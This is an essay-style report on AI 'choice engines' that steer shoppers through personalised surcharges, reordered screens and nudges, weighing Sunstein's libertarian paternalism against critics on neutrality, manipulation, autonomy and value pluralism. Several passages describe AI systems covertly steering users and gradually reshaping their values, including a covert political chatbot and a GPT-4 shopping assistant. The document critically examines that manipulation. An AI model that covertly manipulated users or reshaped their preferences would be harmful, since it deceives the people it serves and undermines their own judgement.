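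McCord describes a more gradual process, which he calls "constitutional drift". Someone has to decide what counts as a bias, and he thinks this will necessarily be the choice engine. At first a person uses its advice to get what she already wants. That advice partly shapes what she wants later, and eventually her wants follow the engine's recommendations, which are themselves based on her wants. The better the advice, the more sensible it is for her to rely on it, and the less practice she gets in judging for herself. Her satisfaction could rise at every stage, even though the engine has come to set the standard for judging her choices in her place.

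It seems too strong to say that the engine must set the standard. The engine could show the shopper what it counts as a mistake and let her change that definition, though many people would never look. McCord's evidence is also about skills rather than values. He cites a study in which school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams they took without it. This shows that people can come to depend on an AI, but not that it changes what they care about. The covert political chatbot hardly changed people's opinions in eight weeks. Tastes in food may be easier to change, since people eat every day and a steering system would have much longer to influence them.

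A related fear is that AI will make people's values simpler, though it need not. A food assistant can more easily predict what a person wants if she always wants a burger and chips, and a company may earn more from customers it can predict. But many recommendation systems pick whatever a person is most likely to click on next, without planning how to change her, and the clickbait they show her may make her later choices harder to predict. A system that does plan ahead might do best by constantly changing her tastes, as long as she keeps buying. Someone who monitors a steering system only for narrowing tastes could therefore miss other ways it changes people.

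Not all of these changes are objectionable. People pick up tastes from friends, travel and cookery classes, and are often glad that they did. Whether a change is acceptable seems to depend on whether the person can direct it, and reverse it if she dislikes the result. A shopper who joins a cookery class knows that it may change what she likes, and she can leave. If she comes to like lentils because a system has ranked them high on her screen for a year, she may never find out that the ranking changed her taste.

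### How to distinguish help from value change

The simplest precaution is to ask people what they want before the steering starts. If the shopper says in January that she would like to eat less pizza at night, and in June that she is pleased that she does, the app has probably helped her with a goal of her own. But this test would also rule out some good changes. For example, someone who has only eaten badly cooked lentils can't endorse in advance a change that would lead her to like them.

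Another test is to switch off the steering for a month or two and then ask the shopper. If she goes back to pizza and says she is happier, her earlier approval probably depended on the steering. If she still approves of eating less pizza, that is more encouraging, but it doesn't prove she wanted this all along, because a habit or an acquired taste can long outlast its cause.

An experiment with several groups could show more. Suppose 40% of shoppers want to cut down on late-night pizza at the start. Six months later, the share is 65% among those the app steered and 42% in a randomly chosen group that it left alone. The steering has raised the share by 23 percentage points, but some people may have changed their minds simply because they learned that they sleep better without pizza.

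To find out, the researchers could give a third group the same facts about sleep without any steering. If about 65% of this group also wanted to cut down, the steering probably taught people something they would have accepted anyway. If only 42% did, the app may well have changed what people care about. That second result would not be conclusive, because people can learn things from a month of good sleep that they can't learn from reading about it.

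For choices like Mary's, researchers could steer one group toward each option. If both groups were equally pleased, their approval would be no reason to prefer either default. Someone independent of the app's operator should run the survey, since an operator who writes the questions can influence the answers.

A stricter rule would judge a steering system by the values people would have had without it, so the system could not improve its score by changing the people who judge it. But the system would get no credit for a good change that people would never have made on their own. A comparison group without steering can also show only how values would have developed on average, not what a particular shopper would have come to want.

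All these tests except the break need people whom the system has not yet influenced. Such people will be hard to find if one app has set the prices and arranged the screens for a whole town for ten years. An operator that wanted to know whether it was helping people would have to record what they wanted before the system started, and keep some of them out of it.

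## Whether prices and defaults can be neutral between ways of living

The second claim of libertarian paternalism is that nobody can leave the shopper alone, even if that might seem safest when no system can be sure what she really prefers. On this view, something will influence her anyway, so it might as well be something good.

### Whether steering is inevitable

The argument that Sunstein and Thaler make has four steps:

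1. Every choice has a setting, such as an order, a wording or a rule for people who do nothing.
2. Every setting influences what people choose.
3. Whoever controls a setting therefore influences people, even by leaving it as it is.
4. The only question left is which influence to have, and the best one makes people better off.

Sunstein (2024) gives the example of television channels, which need numbers. People are more likely to choose channel 2 or 3 than channel 150 or 200, although switching takes almost no effort.

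In the Storrs Lectures, Sunstein makes a weaker claim than the one in the fourth step. He grants that officials can avoid some paternalism by dropping warnings and replacing many defaults with questions people must answer. But he thinks they cannot avoid choice architecture altogether, and that none of it is entirely neutral.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, first replies that many settings make little difference. Researchers have to work hard to find a rewording that changes people's choices much, and some known effects fade with practice. For example, the tendency to overvalue what one owns, seen in the students with coffee mugs, is weaker in people who have experience trading. This reply is more convincing for wording than for defaults, which can have large effects. Koralus accepts that some choices need a default, because nobody has enough attention to fill in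 a form about everything. A grocery app also has to put some product at the top of the screen.

His second reply is that an unplanned setting should not be counted as designed. Many old cities grew gradually as people built around whatever was in the way. Calling that growth urban planning would make urban planning inevitable, but only by stripping the term of its meaning. Sunstein does use "architecture" this broadly, and counts a gust of wind and a full moon as examples. Choice architecture in this sense is inevitable, but its inevitability does not justify a deliberate intervention such as a surcharge on pizza.

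Koralus also argues that a liberal government needs the distinction between acting and leaving people alone, which Sunstein thinks may be incoherent. Such a government allows many things it would have no right to bring about, such as unwise marriages. If leaving people alone were another way of steering them, the government would be responsible for every choice it could have influenced, and every part of life would be its business.

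Ivanković and Moles (2025) give the best reply on Sunstein's behalf in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*. They agree that nudging and paternalism are avoidable, and that the influence of settings is unavoidable only in a trivial sense. But they think that knowing what each setting will do can change a person's position. In their example, Carolyn manages a school cafeteria and can predict roughly what people will eat under each possible layout, including the present one. When a customer complains that she is manipulating him, she replies that she has to pick some layout and knows what each will do. If she resigned and an equally expert successor kept a layout that untrained staff had put up by accident, he would control what people ate just as much as she had. The customer would have a better complaint against Naïve Bill, who knows only one trick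 and could have left it untried.

This argument applies well to a steering system. Carolyn needs to predict only how a crowd will respond, and an app's operator can learn that by testing layouts on thousands of customers. Once the operator has the results, keeping the old screen is also a decision about what people will eat. The operator could refuse to run these tests, but a shop that tests its screens to raise profits will already know much of this.

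Ivanković and Moles consider randomising the layout, but mostly reject it. Nobody knows what a random park would look like, and a random cafeteria might give the best spot to iron-enriched food that harms people with a rare blood condition. Randomising is easier for an app, but a shuffled list would make it harder for a shopper to find milk. The app could instead sort products by price or by how well they match her search. These rules also influence her, but applying them doesn't require a view of how she should live.

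Their conclusion is also narrower than the fourth step. It permits Carolyn to choose a layout for its effects, but doesn't establish which effects she should choose. It also doesn't justify the 30-cent surcharge. A grocer has to charge something for pizza, but can charge everyone a price based on costs and ordinary demand.

### Three senses of neutrality

Sunstein's remark that no architecture is entirely neutral is true in one sense of the word and doubtful in others. The political theorist Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), sets out definitions that separate them:

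- A policy is neutral in effect if it makes no conception of the good more or less successful than its rivals, compared with some suitable baseline. Success can mean having more followers or being easier to live by.
- A policy is neutral in aim if nobody adopts it in order to make one conception more or less successful.
- A policy is neutral in justification if the basic reason for it doesn't depend on a judgement about the value of a particular conception.

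A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks only to recover the health care costs that their drinkers impose on others. It isn't trying to change how anyone lives, but a life with plenty of cola now costs more.

Suppose a city subsidises opera because it considers opera a better way to spend an evening than football, but the singers' agents take the whole subsidy. Ticket prices and audiences stay the same. The policy has almost no effect on how people live, but its aim and justification still favour one way of living over another.

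Suppose a government makes pension saving the default because it wants citizens to become thriftier, so that it can spend less on poor pensioners. Saving public money is a neutral reason, but the government acts on it by trying to make one way of living more common.

| Policy | Neutral in effect? | Neutral in aim? | Neutral in justification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar tax to recover costs to others | No | Yes | Yes |
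| Opera subsidy to improve taste, absorbed by agents | Yes | No | No |
| Pension default to create thrifty citizens and save public money | No | No | Yes |

These results depend on the reasons for the policies as well as the policies themselves. In the drinks experiment described earlier, most of the optimal tax was meant to correct buyers' own errors, so a government that charged the full amount would have to defend its estimates of both those errors and the health care costs.

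Patten thinks neutrality of effect is too strict a standard, because almost every policy fails it. Even freedom of speech and religion makes it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their followers. But he thinks the two tests based on intentions are too easy to pass. A government might establish the majority's church only to strengthen its own authority, without any view about whether the religion is true. It could then claim a neutral intention, yet members of other religions would hardly call the policy neutral.

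Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state does for each way of living. A 15% tax on goods that one group needs and a 25% tax on goods that a rival group needs is unequal treatment, even if nobody meant it as a judgement and nobody changes how they live. Opening a public field to every sport is equal treatment, even if softball players can find enough people for a game and cricketers can't. He thinks the state has a strong reason to treat ways of living equally, but that other reasons can outweigh it.

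### The dispute over whether power should be neutral

Liberals who defend neutrality start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about how to live. John Rawls thought that once income and wealth are justly distributed, a state has no more right to make people pay for benefits that only others want than to make them cover others' private expenses. Opera lovers, for example, may have their opera if they pay for it themselves. He also thought that people need to feel that their plans are worth carrying out, and that official disapproval might damage this feeling.

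Ronald Dworkin held that no government should justify spending by assuming that looking at a Titian is more worthwhile than watching football on television. Hume (2024), in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, notes that defenders of state neutrality differ over how far the principle extends. Rawls applied it to constitutional essentials and basic justice, which leaves at least some room for a majority to favour opera. Jonathan Quong also applies it to everyday decisions, such as where to build a park. The price of a pizza would fall under Quong's version but perhaps not under Rawls's.

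In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Marshall, Quong bases much of his case on what paternalism implies about people. He asks why citizens with fair shares of rights and resources would need a subsidy to pursue good options. The usual answer is that they would otherwise choose badly. Acting on this judgement means denying that competent adults can run their own lives, which Quong considers wrong unless the reasons are compelling. The surcharge is a clear example, because the app adds it only when it predicts the shopper will make a mistake.

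Neutralists have most trouble explaining why disagreement should stop the state from acting on views about the good life but not on views about justice. People also disagree deeply about taxes, punishment and welfare, and no neutralist wants the state to stop acting on those. Quong answers that reasonable people who disagree about justice still share a framework, because they all regard society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. But an atheist and a devout Catholic who argue about sex before marriage may share no framework. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* disputes this answer.

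Quong's answer is partly true by definition, since he counts people as reasonable only if they accept that framework. It also seems weakest in the cases a steering system would mostly handle. The app's designers and the shopper, for example, agree that sleep and pleasure both matter and disagree only about how much, so they have more in common than the atheist and the Catholic do. But Quong's complaint about paternalism doesn't depend on this distinction, because even someone who shares all the shopper's values may not be entitled to correct her choice of dinner.

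Perfectionists reject neutrality and hold that the state may promote ways of living because they are good. Joseph Raz, the most influential recent perfectionist, thought that a good life in modern conditions is largely one that a person shapes through her own choices, which requires a range of worthwhile options. He feared that a strictly neutral state would let many cherished parts of a culture die out. He also thought that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. He concluded that the state should avoid coercing people into good lives but may make good options cheaper and worthless ones more expensive.

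That nearly describes a steering system, and Raz's theory may be the best philosophical defence of one. Raz believed there are many good and incompatible ways to live, so his theory doesn't require everybody to live the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a similar compromise, in which the state may favour good lives over bad ones but stays neutral between good lives that reason cannot rank.

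Quong argues that Raz faces a dilemma. Raz opposes coercion and manipulation because they make people less independent, but Quong thinks many subsidies are manipulative. If Quong is right, respecting autonomy rules out much of what Raz wanted to allow. But if autonomy matters only when people use it well, it is hard to see what is wrong with hypnotising people so that they never consider bad films. This would involve no threat of prison and would leave every good film available, yet it would be a gross intrusion.

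The philosopher George Sher replies that every government shapes preferences and incentives, whether or not it means to, so doing this on purpose need not reduce anyone's autonomy further. This is the inevitability argument applied to prices, and it has the same limit. It may show that a deliberate surcharge disturbs a shopper's reasoning no more than an accidental price rise does. But neutralists also object that a surcharge imposed for her own good insults her by treating her as someone who can't be trusted to decide for herself, which an accidental price rise doesn't do.

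### Whether unsteered prices are neutral

A neutralist might conclude that a steering system should leave market prices as they are. Patten counts the market among the ways a state can treat people equally, because its rules don't favor opera over football. He doesn't claim that it produces equal results, since unusual or expensive tastes may be hard to satisfy. In the terms used above, ordinary prices are neutral in aim and treatment but not in effect.

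Prices also give more weight to the wants of people with more money. Suppose a hall is free on Friday night. Eight people would pay $50 each to hear a string quartet there, and 30 would pay $10 each to hold a domino tournament. The quartet gets the hall, because its audience would pay $400 in total and the domino players only $300. But if the domino players earn far less than the quartet's audience, and would pay $20 each if the two groups had equal incomes, then with equal incomes they would offer $600 and get the hall. Whoever settled the distribution of income has therefore helped decide who gets the hall, even though nobody has decided that quartets are better than dominoes.

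Dworkin saw this problem. He argued that an equal share of resources can be defined only through market exchange, but insisted that people must enter the market on equal terms. His defence of markets begins with people on a desert island where nobody yet owns anything, as Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) explains. The Mises Institute's *Dworkin*, a libertarian review of his book, accepts that some people have more "dollar votes" than others, but denies that governments have a legitimate role in correcting this.

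If Dworkin is right, existing prices are a poor standard of neutrality, but that is a reason to give the domino players more money, not to make quartets more expensive or lentils cheaper. The philosopher Harry Brighouse similarly thinks that, instead of arts programmes, residents of poor districts should get wealth to spend as they choose.

Prices also leave out much that people care about. *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, 2019) describes this gap between market value and ethical value. Prices carry some ethical information, since farmers will supply eggs from well-treated hens if enough customers want them. But prices reflect only what buyers know, and they miss whatever nobody trades. A worker who loses her job also loses companionship and a sense of purpose, which she can't buy separately. And the people with the fewest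 scruples are the most likely to take up a business that harms others.

Taxes, permits or limits can correct prices for such harms. According to Korinek, each of these requires a political choice about how to value the harm. Leaving a price uncorrected is also such a choice, because buyers then act as though the harm counted for nothing. Korinek handles disagreement by relying only on values that the vast majority of people share. This works reasonably well for pollution but helps little with pizza, because people share no such agreement on how much a late dinner with friends is worth.

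Koralus values unsteered prices for a different reason, because they adjust as millions of people respond to what they see. A default depends on somebody's model of the world, which may go out of date. For example, default pension plans usually put savings into funds that track the stock market, which would serve savers badly if privately owned AI companies came to earn most of the economy's profits. A steering system could revise its model, but if it sets prices everywhere, it will have fewer independent choices to learn from.

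### A graded test for imposing a way of life

Almost no price or policy is neutral in its effects, so steering can't count as an imposition merely because it suits some people better than others. But well-intended steering can still be an imposition, as the example of the established church shows. Three questions together give a more useful test.

1. Does the justification need a contested ranking of goods? This comes from neutrality of justification. A neutral reason has to be sincere, and Hume suggests checking whether the policy serves it efficiently compared with the known alternatives. It also helps to ask whether the charge would disappear if the neutral reason did.
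2. Do the errors fall on one way of life? Every system makes mistakes. If they are scattered, most people bear a few of them, but if they fall mainly on one group, its members pay more to live as they do. This is the unfairness behind Patten's neutrality of treatment.
3. Do the effects across markets point the same way? A person can easily absorb one small surcharge. If food, travel and entertainment all cost more for people who live as she does, the total may change what kind of life she can afford.

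The answers are matters of degree, and so is the imposition. The ranking matters most because, without a contested one, concentrated errors and effects that add up are reasons to compensate people but not evidence that anyone has imposed a view of how to live. If the ranking is contested, those errors and effects are a measure of how much that view burdens people who reject it. A perfectionist could accept all this and still hold that imposing a sound view is sometimes right.

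Scale also affects who needs to pass the test. Patten thinks governments have a reason to be neutral that doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. One bookshop that gives churchgoers a discount doesn't harm anyone's way of life. A system that sets prices in most of a town's shops has power much more like a government's, whoever owns it.

A carbon price does well on neutrality, although it favours some ways of living by making petrol, flights and gas heating more expensive. Its justification is the harm that emissions do to others. Putting a figure on that harm means deciding how much the losses of future people should count, which is contested, but the dispute is about what people owe each other, not how to live. This argument will be less persuasive to people who doubt Quong's distinction between justice and the good life. Errors in the figure would fall hardest on people who drive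 long distances or live in cold houses, so there is a good case for returning the money to them while keeping the price in place. The charge also ends when the harm does, so someone whose car runs on clean electricity can drive just as far without paying it.

Whether a surcharge on gambling is neutral depends on the reason for it. Sunstein cites research suggesting that cigarette taxes make smokers happier. Similar evidence about gamblers would support a surcharge on the grounds that it makes their own lives go better, without any claim that gambling is a low pastime. If the real reason is that a betting shop is a worthless place to spend an evening, the surcharge depends on a contested ranking of pastimes, and mistakes in that ranking would burden people who bet small sums for companionship. A surcharge in one market is a mild imposition at most, but the imposition would be heavier if the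 same system also raised prices for bars, late-night food and taxis home.

The surcharge on evening pizza is less neutral, unless the shopper asked for it, because justifying it means ranking tomorrow's energy above tonight's pleasure. The app must also rely partly on what it knows about similar customers, so its errors will tend to fall on people who eat late for good reasons, such as nurses coming off a late shift, families from places where dinner starts at ten, and Muslims breaking the Ramadan fast when the sun sets late. One 30-cent charge would hardly matter to them. But suppose a nurse spends $400 a month on food, travel and entertainment at night, and the system adds 5% to all of it. She would pay $240 a year more. A neighbour who spends the same amount during the day and gets a 5% discount would pay $240 less, so the two would be $480 a year apart because they keep different hours.

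Giving churchgoers cheaper goods because worship is good for people fails all three parts of the test. Giving joggers discounts on shoes, food and insurance would also amount to official support for one way of spending time. These discounts seem less objectionable because almost everyone values health, but valuing health doesn't settle whether an hour's run is better than an hour of chess.

A discount for joggers isn't neutral, even if the operator justifies it by saying that joggers cost the health service less. If churchgoers also cost it less, the same reasoning would support a church discount, but most people who welcomed the joggers' discount would still object to that one. This is partly because religion is usually closer to a person's sense of who she is, and Patten thinks policies that burden religious commitments need an especially strong justification. The joggers' discount is therefore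 the milder imposition of the two.

If a discount for jogging is meant to reduce health costs, swimmers, dancers and gardeners should get the same discount for the same saving. But an AI would probably rely on the data it has, and a phone records a run much better than a swim. It would then wrongly deny the discount to people who keep fit in ways it can't detect.

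## What freedom to opt out protects when steering is everywhere

The nurse who pays an extra $240 a year for keeping late hours can still buy everything she bought before. This matters to libertarian paternalists, whose third claim is that steering leaves people free as long as they can opt out. Sunstein relies on this claim again in *Liberal AI*, where he says choice engines can correct people's biases and still preserve their autonomy.

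An opt-out lets a person leave a default she dislikes without giving reasons, so a planner who misjudges her does less damage than one who bans what she wants. But it protects her only if she notices the other option and can judge it. If the grocery app still sells the pizza but has moved it to the fourth screen, the shopper may never see it. Even when the pizza is in plain view, she may have little idea whether she would be better off with it if the app has picked her dinners for ten years.

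### Which nudges people can notice

In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Hansen and Jespersen (2013) find an inconsistency in the usual defence of nudges. Advocates justify nudging by saying that people often fail to act on their considered preferences. They then say that anyone who disagrees with a nudge can easily do something else, which assumes that the same people reliably notice and resist nudges that don't suit them.

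How serious this is depends on the nudge. Hansen and Jespersen ask whether people can readily work out a nudge's purpose and how it works, and whether the nudge makes them think or acts on behaviour they hardly think about.

| | Aim and method easy to recognise | Aim and method hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes people think | "Look right" painted on a London street | A doctor's choice of words in describing the risks of a treatment |
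| Acts on automatic behaviour | Calming music as passengers board a plane | Smaller plates in a cafeteria |

A tourist who reads "look right" can ignore it, so she is free to opt out in practice as well as in principle. Passengers may relax before they think about the music, but they can tell what the airline is doing. Hansen and Jespersen reserve the word "manipulation" for nudges that people would struggle to recognise. The app's reordered screen probably qualifies, since most shoppers would assume that the lentils at the top were popular or that someone had paid to put them there. A label reading "shown first because you liked these last week" would correct that assumption.

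The nudge can still work with the line in place. The philosopher Bovens thinks nudges "work best in the dark", but Hansen and Jespersen point to several that people clearly understand, including the Save More Tomorrow pension plan. People also don't always resist a nudge they notice. The GPT-4 shopping assistant described earlier changed choices by about 30 percentage points among people who had noticed its steering.

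### Manipulation and visible prices

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to understand her decision. Persuasion offers her reasons and coercion leaves her only one reasonable option, but she usually knows when either is happening. On this definition, nutrition labels are not manipulative, while placing healthy food at eye level plausibly is. Susser and colleagues allow that a large enough benefit might still justify it.

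The definition explains why a visible price change differs from a nudge that works through inattention. The shopper sees $6.30 and can weigh it against how much she wants the pizza. The charge still works when she understands it, whereas the reordered screen works largely because she doesn't think about the order. The surcharge is therefore more open than the nudge, but it does worse on the libertarian paternalists' test that opting out should be cheap, because she has to pay extra if she still wants the pizza.

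A personalised price is harder to classify, because the shopper sees what she pays but not what others pay. If she knew that her neighbour pays $6.00, she might ask why, get him to order for her or try another shop. Without that knowledge, she may assume that cheese has gone up, and the app leaves her to act on that false belief even though it has shown her nothing false.

Susser and colleagues also ask whether an influence exploits a weakness or tries to correct it. On their account, raising a price when she is too tired to compare shops is manipulation, and a secret surcharge meant to spare her a regret is a borderline case. The secrecy seems to be the main problem. A grocer who hides the surcharge because she would object to it is bypassing her judgement, even if his motive is kind. Listing the personal surcharge on a separate line would avoid this, but New York's notice doesn't require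 it.

People can argue about a sugar tax because they all pay the same rate. Personalized nudges don't give them that shared experience, even if each buyer is fully informed. Koralus observes that if one person sees a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they have no common starting point for a political argument. If everyone receives different nudges, all they share may be a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he thinks would be as useless as a cookie banner.

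### Steering that learns from refusals

Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, asks what would happen if a cafeteria rearranged itself for every person who walked in. Websites and apps already do this, and people barely notice them because they focus on what they are using a familiar tool to do. The legal scholar Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, uses "hypernudge" for steering that adapts to each person and keeps updating. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from her new location. A speed hump, by contrast, treats every driver alike, including ambulance drivers.

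Opting out has a different effect when a system adapts to refusals. When a diner ignores the fruit in an ordinary cafeteria, the fruit stays where it is. When a shopper scrolls past the lentils in an app, the app records that lentils didn't work on her and can try soup tomorrow. She avoids the lentils that evening, but her refusal also helps the app steer her later. Drivers rarely mind a satnav adapting in this way because they chose the destination, whereas the shopper may never have chosen the goal the app steers her toward.

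### What forty nudges a day add up to

Suppose the shopper needs 15 seconds to notice that the app has preselected something, find the alternative and choose it. If she meets 40 such nudges a day, refusing them all takes ten minutes, or about 60 hours over a year. If she instead refuses none of them, and each has a 1.4% chance of changing her choice, in line with the average effect in the American government trials, the year's 14,600 nudges would change about 200 of her choices.

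These figures also show why she will seldom opt out. She would spend about 18 minutes refusing nudges for every choice she kept from changing, and few decisions about dinner are worth that much time. Letting each nudge pass is sensible, so nudges can change 200 of her choices in a year without her being careless. In a town of 10,000 such shoppers, that comes to about two million changed choices a year.

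The sum is only an illustration, since the 40 nudges and the 15 seconds are guesses. The 1.4% comes mostly from letters and emails, and a default might have a much larger effect and a reordered list a much smaller one. The trials measured how many people acted on a single occasion, so the sum assumes that the shopper resembles the average person and that nudges neither wear off nor interfere with one another. Ivanković and Engelen (2023), in *Market nudges and autonomy*, call this accumulation "nudge stacking". They think more nudges probably mean less control, but grant that some may cancel out, that people may learn to ignore them, and that the research is still lacking. They also suspect that stacking affects poor people most, because money worries already take up much of their attention.

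The effect of the 200 changes depends on whether they share a direction. The shopper has lost very little if they are scattered among brands of soap and pasta, but they could change how she spends her evenings if they all move her toward earlier and plainer dinners.

An operator could cut the time needed to opt out to 15 seconds by offering a single switch for all 40 nudges, but the user would also lose the nudges she likes. Or it could ask for her consent once, when she installs the app. Yeung doubts that this kind of consent means much. She cites a 2008 estimate that reading the privacy policies people encounter online would take each person 244 hours a year, about four times as long as the 40 daily opt-outs. People also judge each agreement separately, although the harm may build up across all of them. And someone who agrees to share her data has not agreed to be deceived.

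### Mill's argument from practice

Even a free and obvious opt-out helps only people who can tell when to use it. Brendan McCord builds his case against Sunstein on this point in the Cosmos Institute's reply to *Liberal AI*. Sunstein relies on Mill's argument that choosers know best, but Mill also thought that choosing makes people better at choosing. He compared judgement and even moral preference to muscles, "improved only by being used", and held that someone who merely follows custom gets no practice in working out what is best.

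McCord applies this to choice engines as follows:

1. People develop judgement by weighing options for themselves.
2. An engine that is usually right takes over the weighing.
3. A person who stops weighing options gradually gets worse at it.
4. She keeps the right to opt out but loses the ability to tell when she should.

This would hardly matter if it happened with one car, but McCord worries about a person who relies on engines for every important decision over a decade. The habit of deferring to a good engine would also leave her exposed if someone later changed the engine's aims. He expects the loss to be unequal, because people who already deliberate well will use engines as tools, while others will let engines decide for them.

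The argument applies to some kinds of steering much more than others. An engine that marks one car "Best For You" weighs the options for the buyer, while a surcharge on a pizza still leaves her to decide whether it is worth $6.30. Much of what a steering system would replace involves no deliberation anyway. A shopper who orders the same frozen pizza most nights is following a habit, which by Mill's account gives her no practice in choosing. She has more to lose from handing over decisions she thinks hard about, such as which job to take or which treatment to have.

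McCord offers three studies from 2025 as early evidence. Bastani and colleagues report that students who had practised with ChatGPT scored lower on an exam, which fits Mill's comparison with muscles. But the exam had right answers and the students took it without ChatGPT, whereas the shopper keeps her app and her choice of dinner has no right answer.

McCord reports that Becker and colleagues found experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI assistants while believing that the AI had made them faster. The study measured work done with AI, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. The slowdown is probably also out of date, because AI coding tools have improved so much since. The misjudgement is more relevant to consumers, because if people can be wrong about whether an AI is helping them, a shopper's decision to keep using the app is weak evidence that it serves her well. Fernandes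 and colleagues reported a similar problem, though only as a correlation: people who knew more about AI judged their own performance with its help less accurately.

None of this research concerned shopping. To test the argument directly, researchers could give one group of shoppers an engine for a year, leave another group to choose unaided, and then ask both to pick a phone contract without help. If the first group chose worse, that would be some evidence that Mill's argument holds for consumers. But the test would measure how well people find the means to a given end, and McCord cares most about whether people still decide for themselves which ends matter.

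### Delegation and the burden of choosing

People also gladly give up choices. Ivanković and Engelen say that many shoppers want to put little thought into a supermarket trip so they can save their attention for decisions they consider important. They give no data for this, but it is plausible. They judge such cases by a test from the philosopher Christman. Roughly, a person acts autonomously on a preference if she would not have resisted the way it developed had she paid attention to it, and if nothing prevented her from reflecting on it. A shopper has therefore lost some autonomy if she would be angry to learn why the lentils were at the top, but not if she would shrug.

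*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test for a loss of autonomy rather than infer it from the manipulation. The app's operator could help by telling a random sample of customers exactly how it had steered them and asking whether they minded.

Delegation may serve Mill's purpose. If the app saves the shopper an hour a week on groceries, she can use it to think about whether to change jobs. Nobody seems to know how often people use the time this way. This argument is also much weaker for the system McCord describes, which would advise her on whether to change jobs too.

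Making people choose can itself be an imposition. Koralus gives the example of a pension form that employees must answer before they can do what they wanted to do. If the app demanded an active answer to all 40 daily choices, and each took 15 seconds, everyone would spend 60 hours a year on them, as only the most determined objectors do now. A shopper who lets an app choose her dinners has also made a decision of her own, and a planner who overruled it to strengthen her judgement would be a paternalist too.

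### Firms already steer their customers

If the app stopped steering the shopper toward lentils, other sellers would still steer her toward other things. Ivanković and Engelen argue that critics have concentrated on governments even though firms have more practice at nudging and stronger reasons to do it. Supermarkets keep milk at the back so that customers walk past other products. When *The Economist* offered a web subscription for $59 and a print and web subscription for $125, 32 of 100 students said they would take the combined one. When it added a print-only subscription, also at $125, 84 said they would. Hardly anyone wants the print-only option, which is there to make the combined one look like a bargain.

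Steering for people's good can also be a cover for selling. Susser gives the example of the Garmin Connect fitness app. When a user had walked less than usual, the app offered ten healthy work habits, one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme.

Ivanković and Engelen think market nudges threaten autonomy more than government nudges do. A democratic government is supposed to keep its nudges easy to resist, respect people's own view of their interests and justify itself in public. Elections and a free press give it some reason to comply, although officials also act in their own interest. Firms have no such duties, and competition pushes them to add more nudges.

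White takes the opposite view in his book *The Manipulation of Choice*. He finds government nudges more disrespectful than firms' nudges because officials presume to know what is good for people, while everybody knows that firms want money. Ivanković and Engelen answer that indifference to customers' interests is also disrespectful, and that expecting tricks in general doesn't help anyone spot a particular one. Both complaints apply to a grocer who adds 30 cents for the shopper's own good, because he presumes to know what is good for her and keeps the money.

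It is therefore fair to compare many nudges with the commercial screen they would replace. If the lentils replace a paid advertisement for crisps, the shopper faces the same number of nudges as before and one of them suits her better, so the 200 changed choices are not all an extra burden. This defence is weaker for a surcharge if the alternative is one price for everybody. It also leaves open whether either kind of steering should be there. A regulator could limit both, and Ivanković and Engelen suggest starting with advertising in some public spaces.

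### An AI that asks questions

Koralus wants AI to help people think instead of steering them. It would act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students consider the main questions on a subject but doesn't push them toward a conclusion. The aim is a judgement that the person would still hold after considering the relevant questions, whoever raised them.

He illustrates the difference with a food delivery app. In a hurry, he would order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would probably choose the same after careful thought. A banner showing what is most popular that day makes him worry about missing out. Although the banner's information is true, it makes his choice less his own, because he orders something else for a reason he would reject on reflection.

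In the shopper's case, the app could drop the surcharge and ask whether she still wants the early night she planned on Sunday. She could answer that her sister has turned up in tears. She would know the app was trying to influence her and would get practice weighing sleep against company.

Questions take time, however. If the shopper thought for 30 seconds before each of the 40 choices, she would spend about 120 hours a year on them, twice as long as opting out of everything would take. Koralus accepts that endless questioning leads to paralysis, and says that someone enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to consider whether there is a better dinner elsewhere. His AI would therefore have to choose which questions to ask, and whoever controls that choice has influence over the shopper. An assistant that always asked about sleep and never about company would steer her toward going to bed,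 just as a surcharge would.

Koralus recognises that a manipulator can ask questions too, so he says the AI must itself be seeking the truth. A user would find this hard to check, particularly when the question is how much an evening with her sister is worth. The assistant would also need to know her intimately, and Koralus wants its privacy protections to be strict enough to preserve freedom of thought. He also wants users to own their assistants so that no company or government can quietly change them. Grocers have little reason to pay for a tool that makes customers hesitate, so she would probably have to buy it herself. She might well switch it off when she shops at 10:30 p.m.

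Koralus's proposal has not been tested. As an early sign that it could work, he cites a study in which conversations with AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Those conversations were meant to lead people to a particular conclusion, whereas his tutor's would not be. His approach looks most promising for large and infrequent decisions, such as choosing a pension or a car, where avoiding a mistake is worth an hour of questions. For a frozen pizza, an honest label and a price that a shopper can compare with her neighbour's would protect most of what matters and take far less time.

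## Value pluralism and what an aligned AI should optimize for

Even an honest assistant has to decide how to weigh a good night's sleep against an evening with friends. Value pluralism is the view that such questions may have no single right answer, because there are several basic goods and no one scale measures them all. If pluralists are right, better data won't solve this weighing problem for a system that steers many markets toward one objective.

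### What value pluralists believe

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known statement of value pluralism in his 1958 Oxford lecture, "Two Concepts of Liberty". He held that goods such as liberty and equality are worth having for their own sake and sometimes conflict. Choosing between them means giving up something of real value, and no formula can prove the choice right. Berlin also thought it dangerous to believe that all good things must fit together in the end, because people who thought they had found a way to achieve this had been willing to sacrifice others for it.

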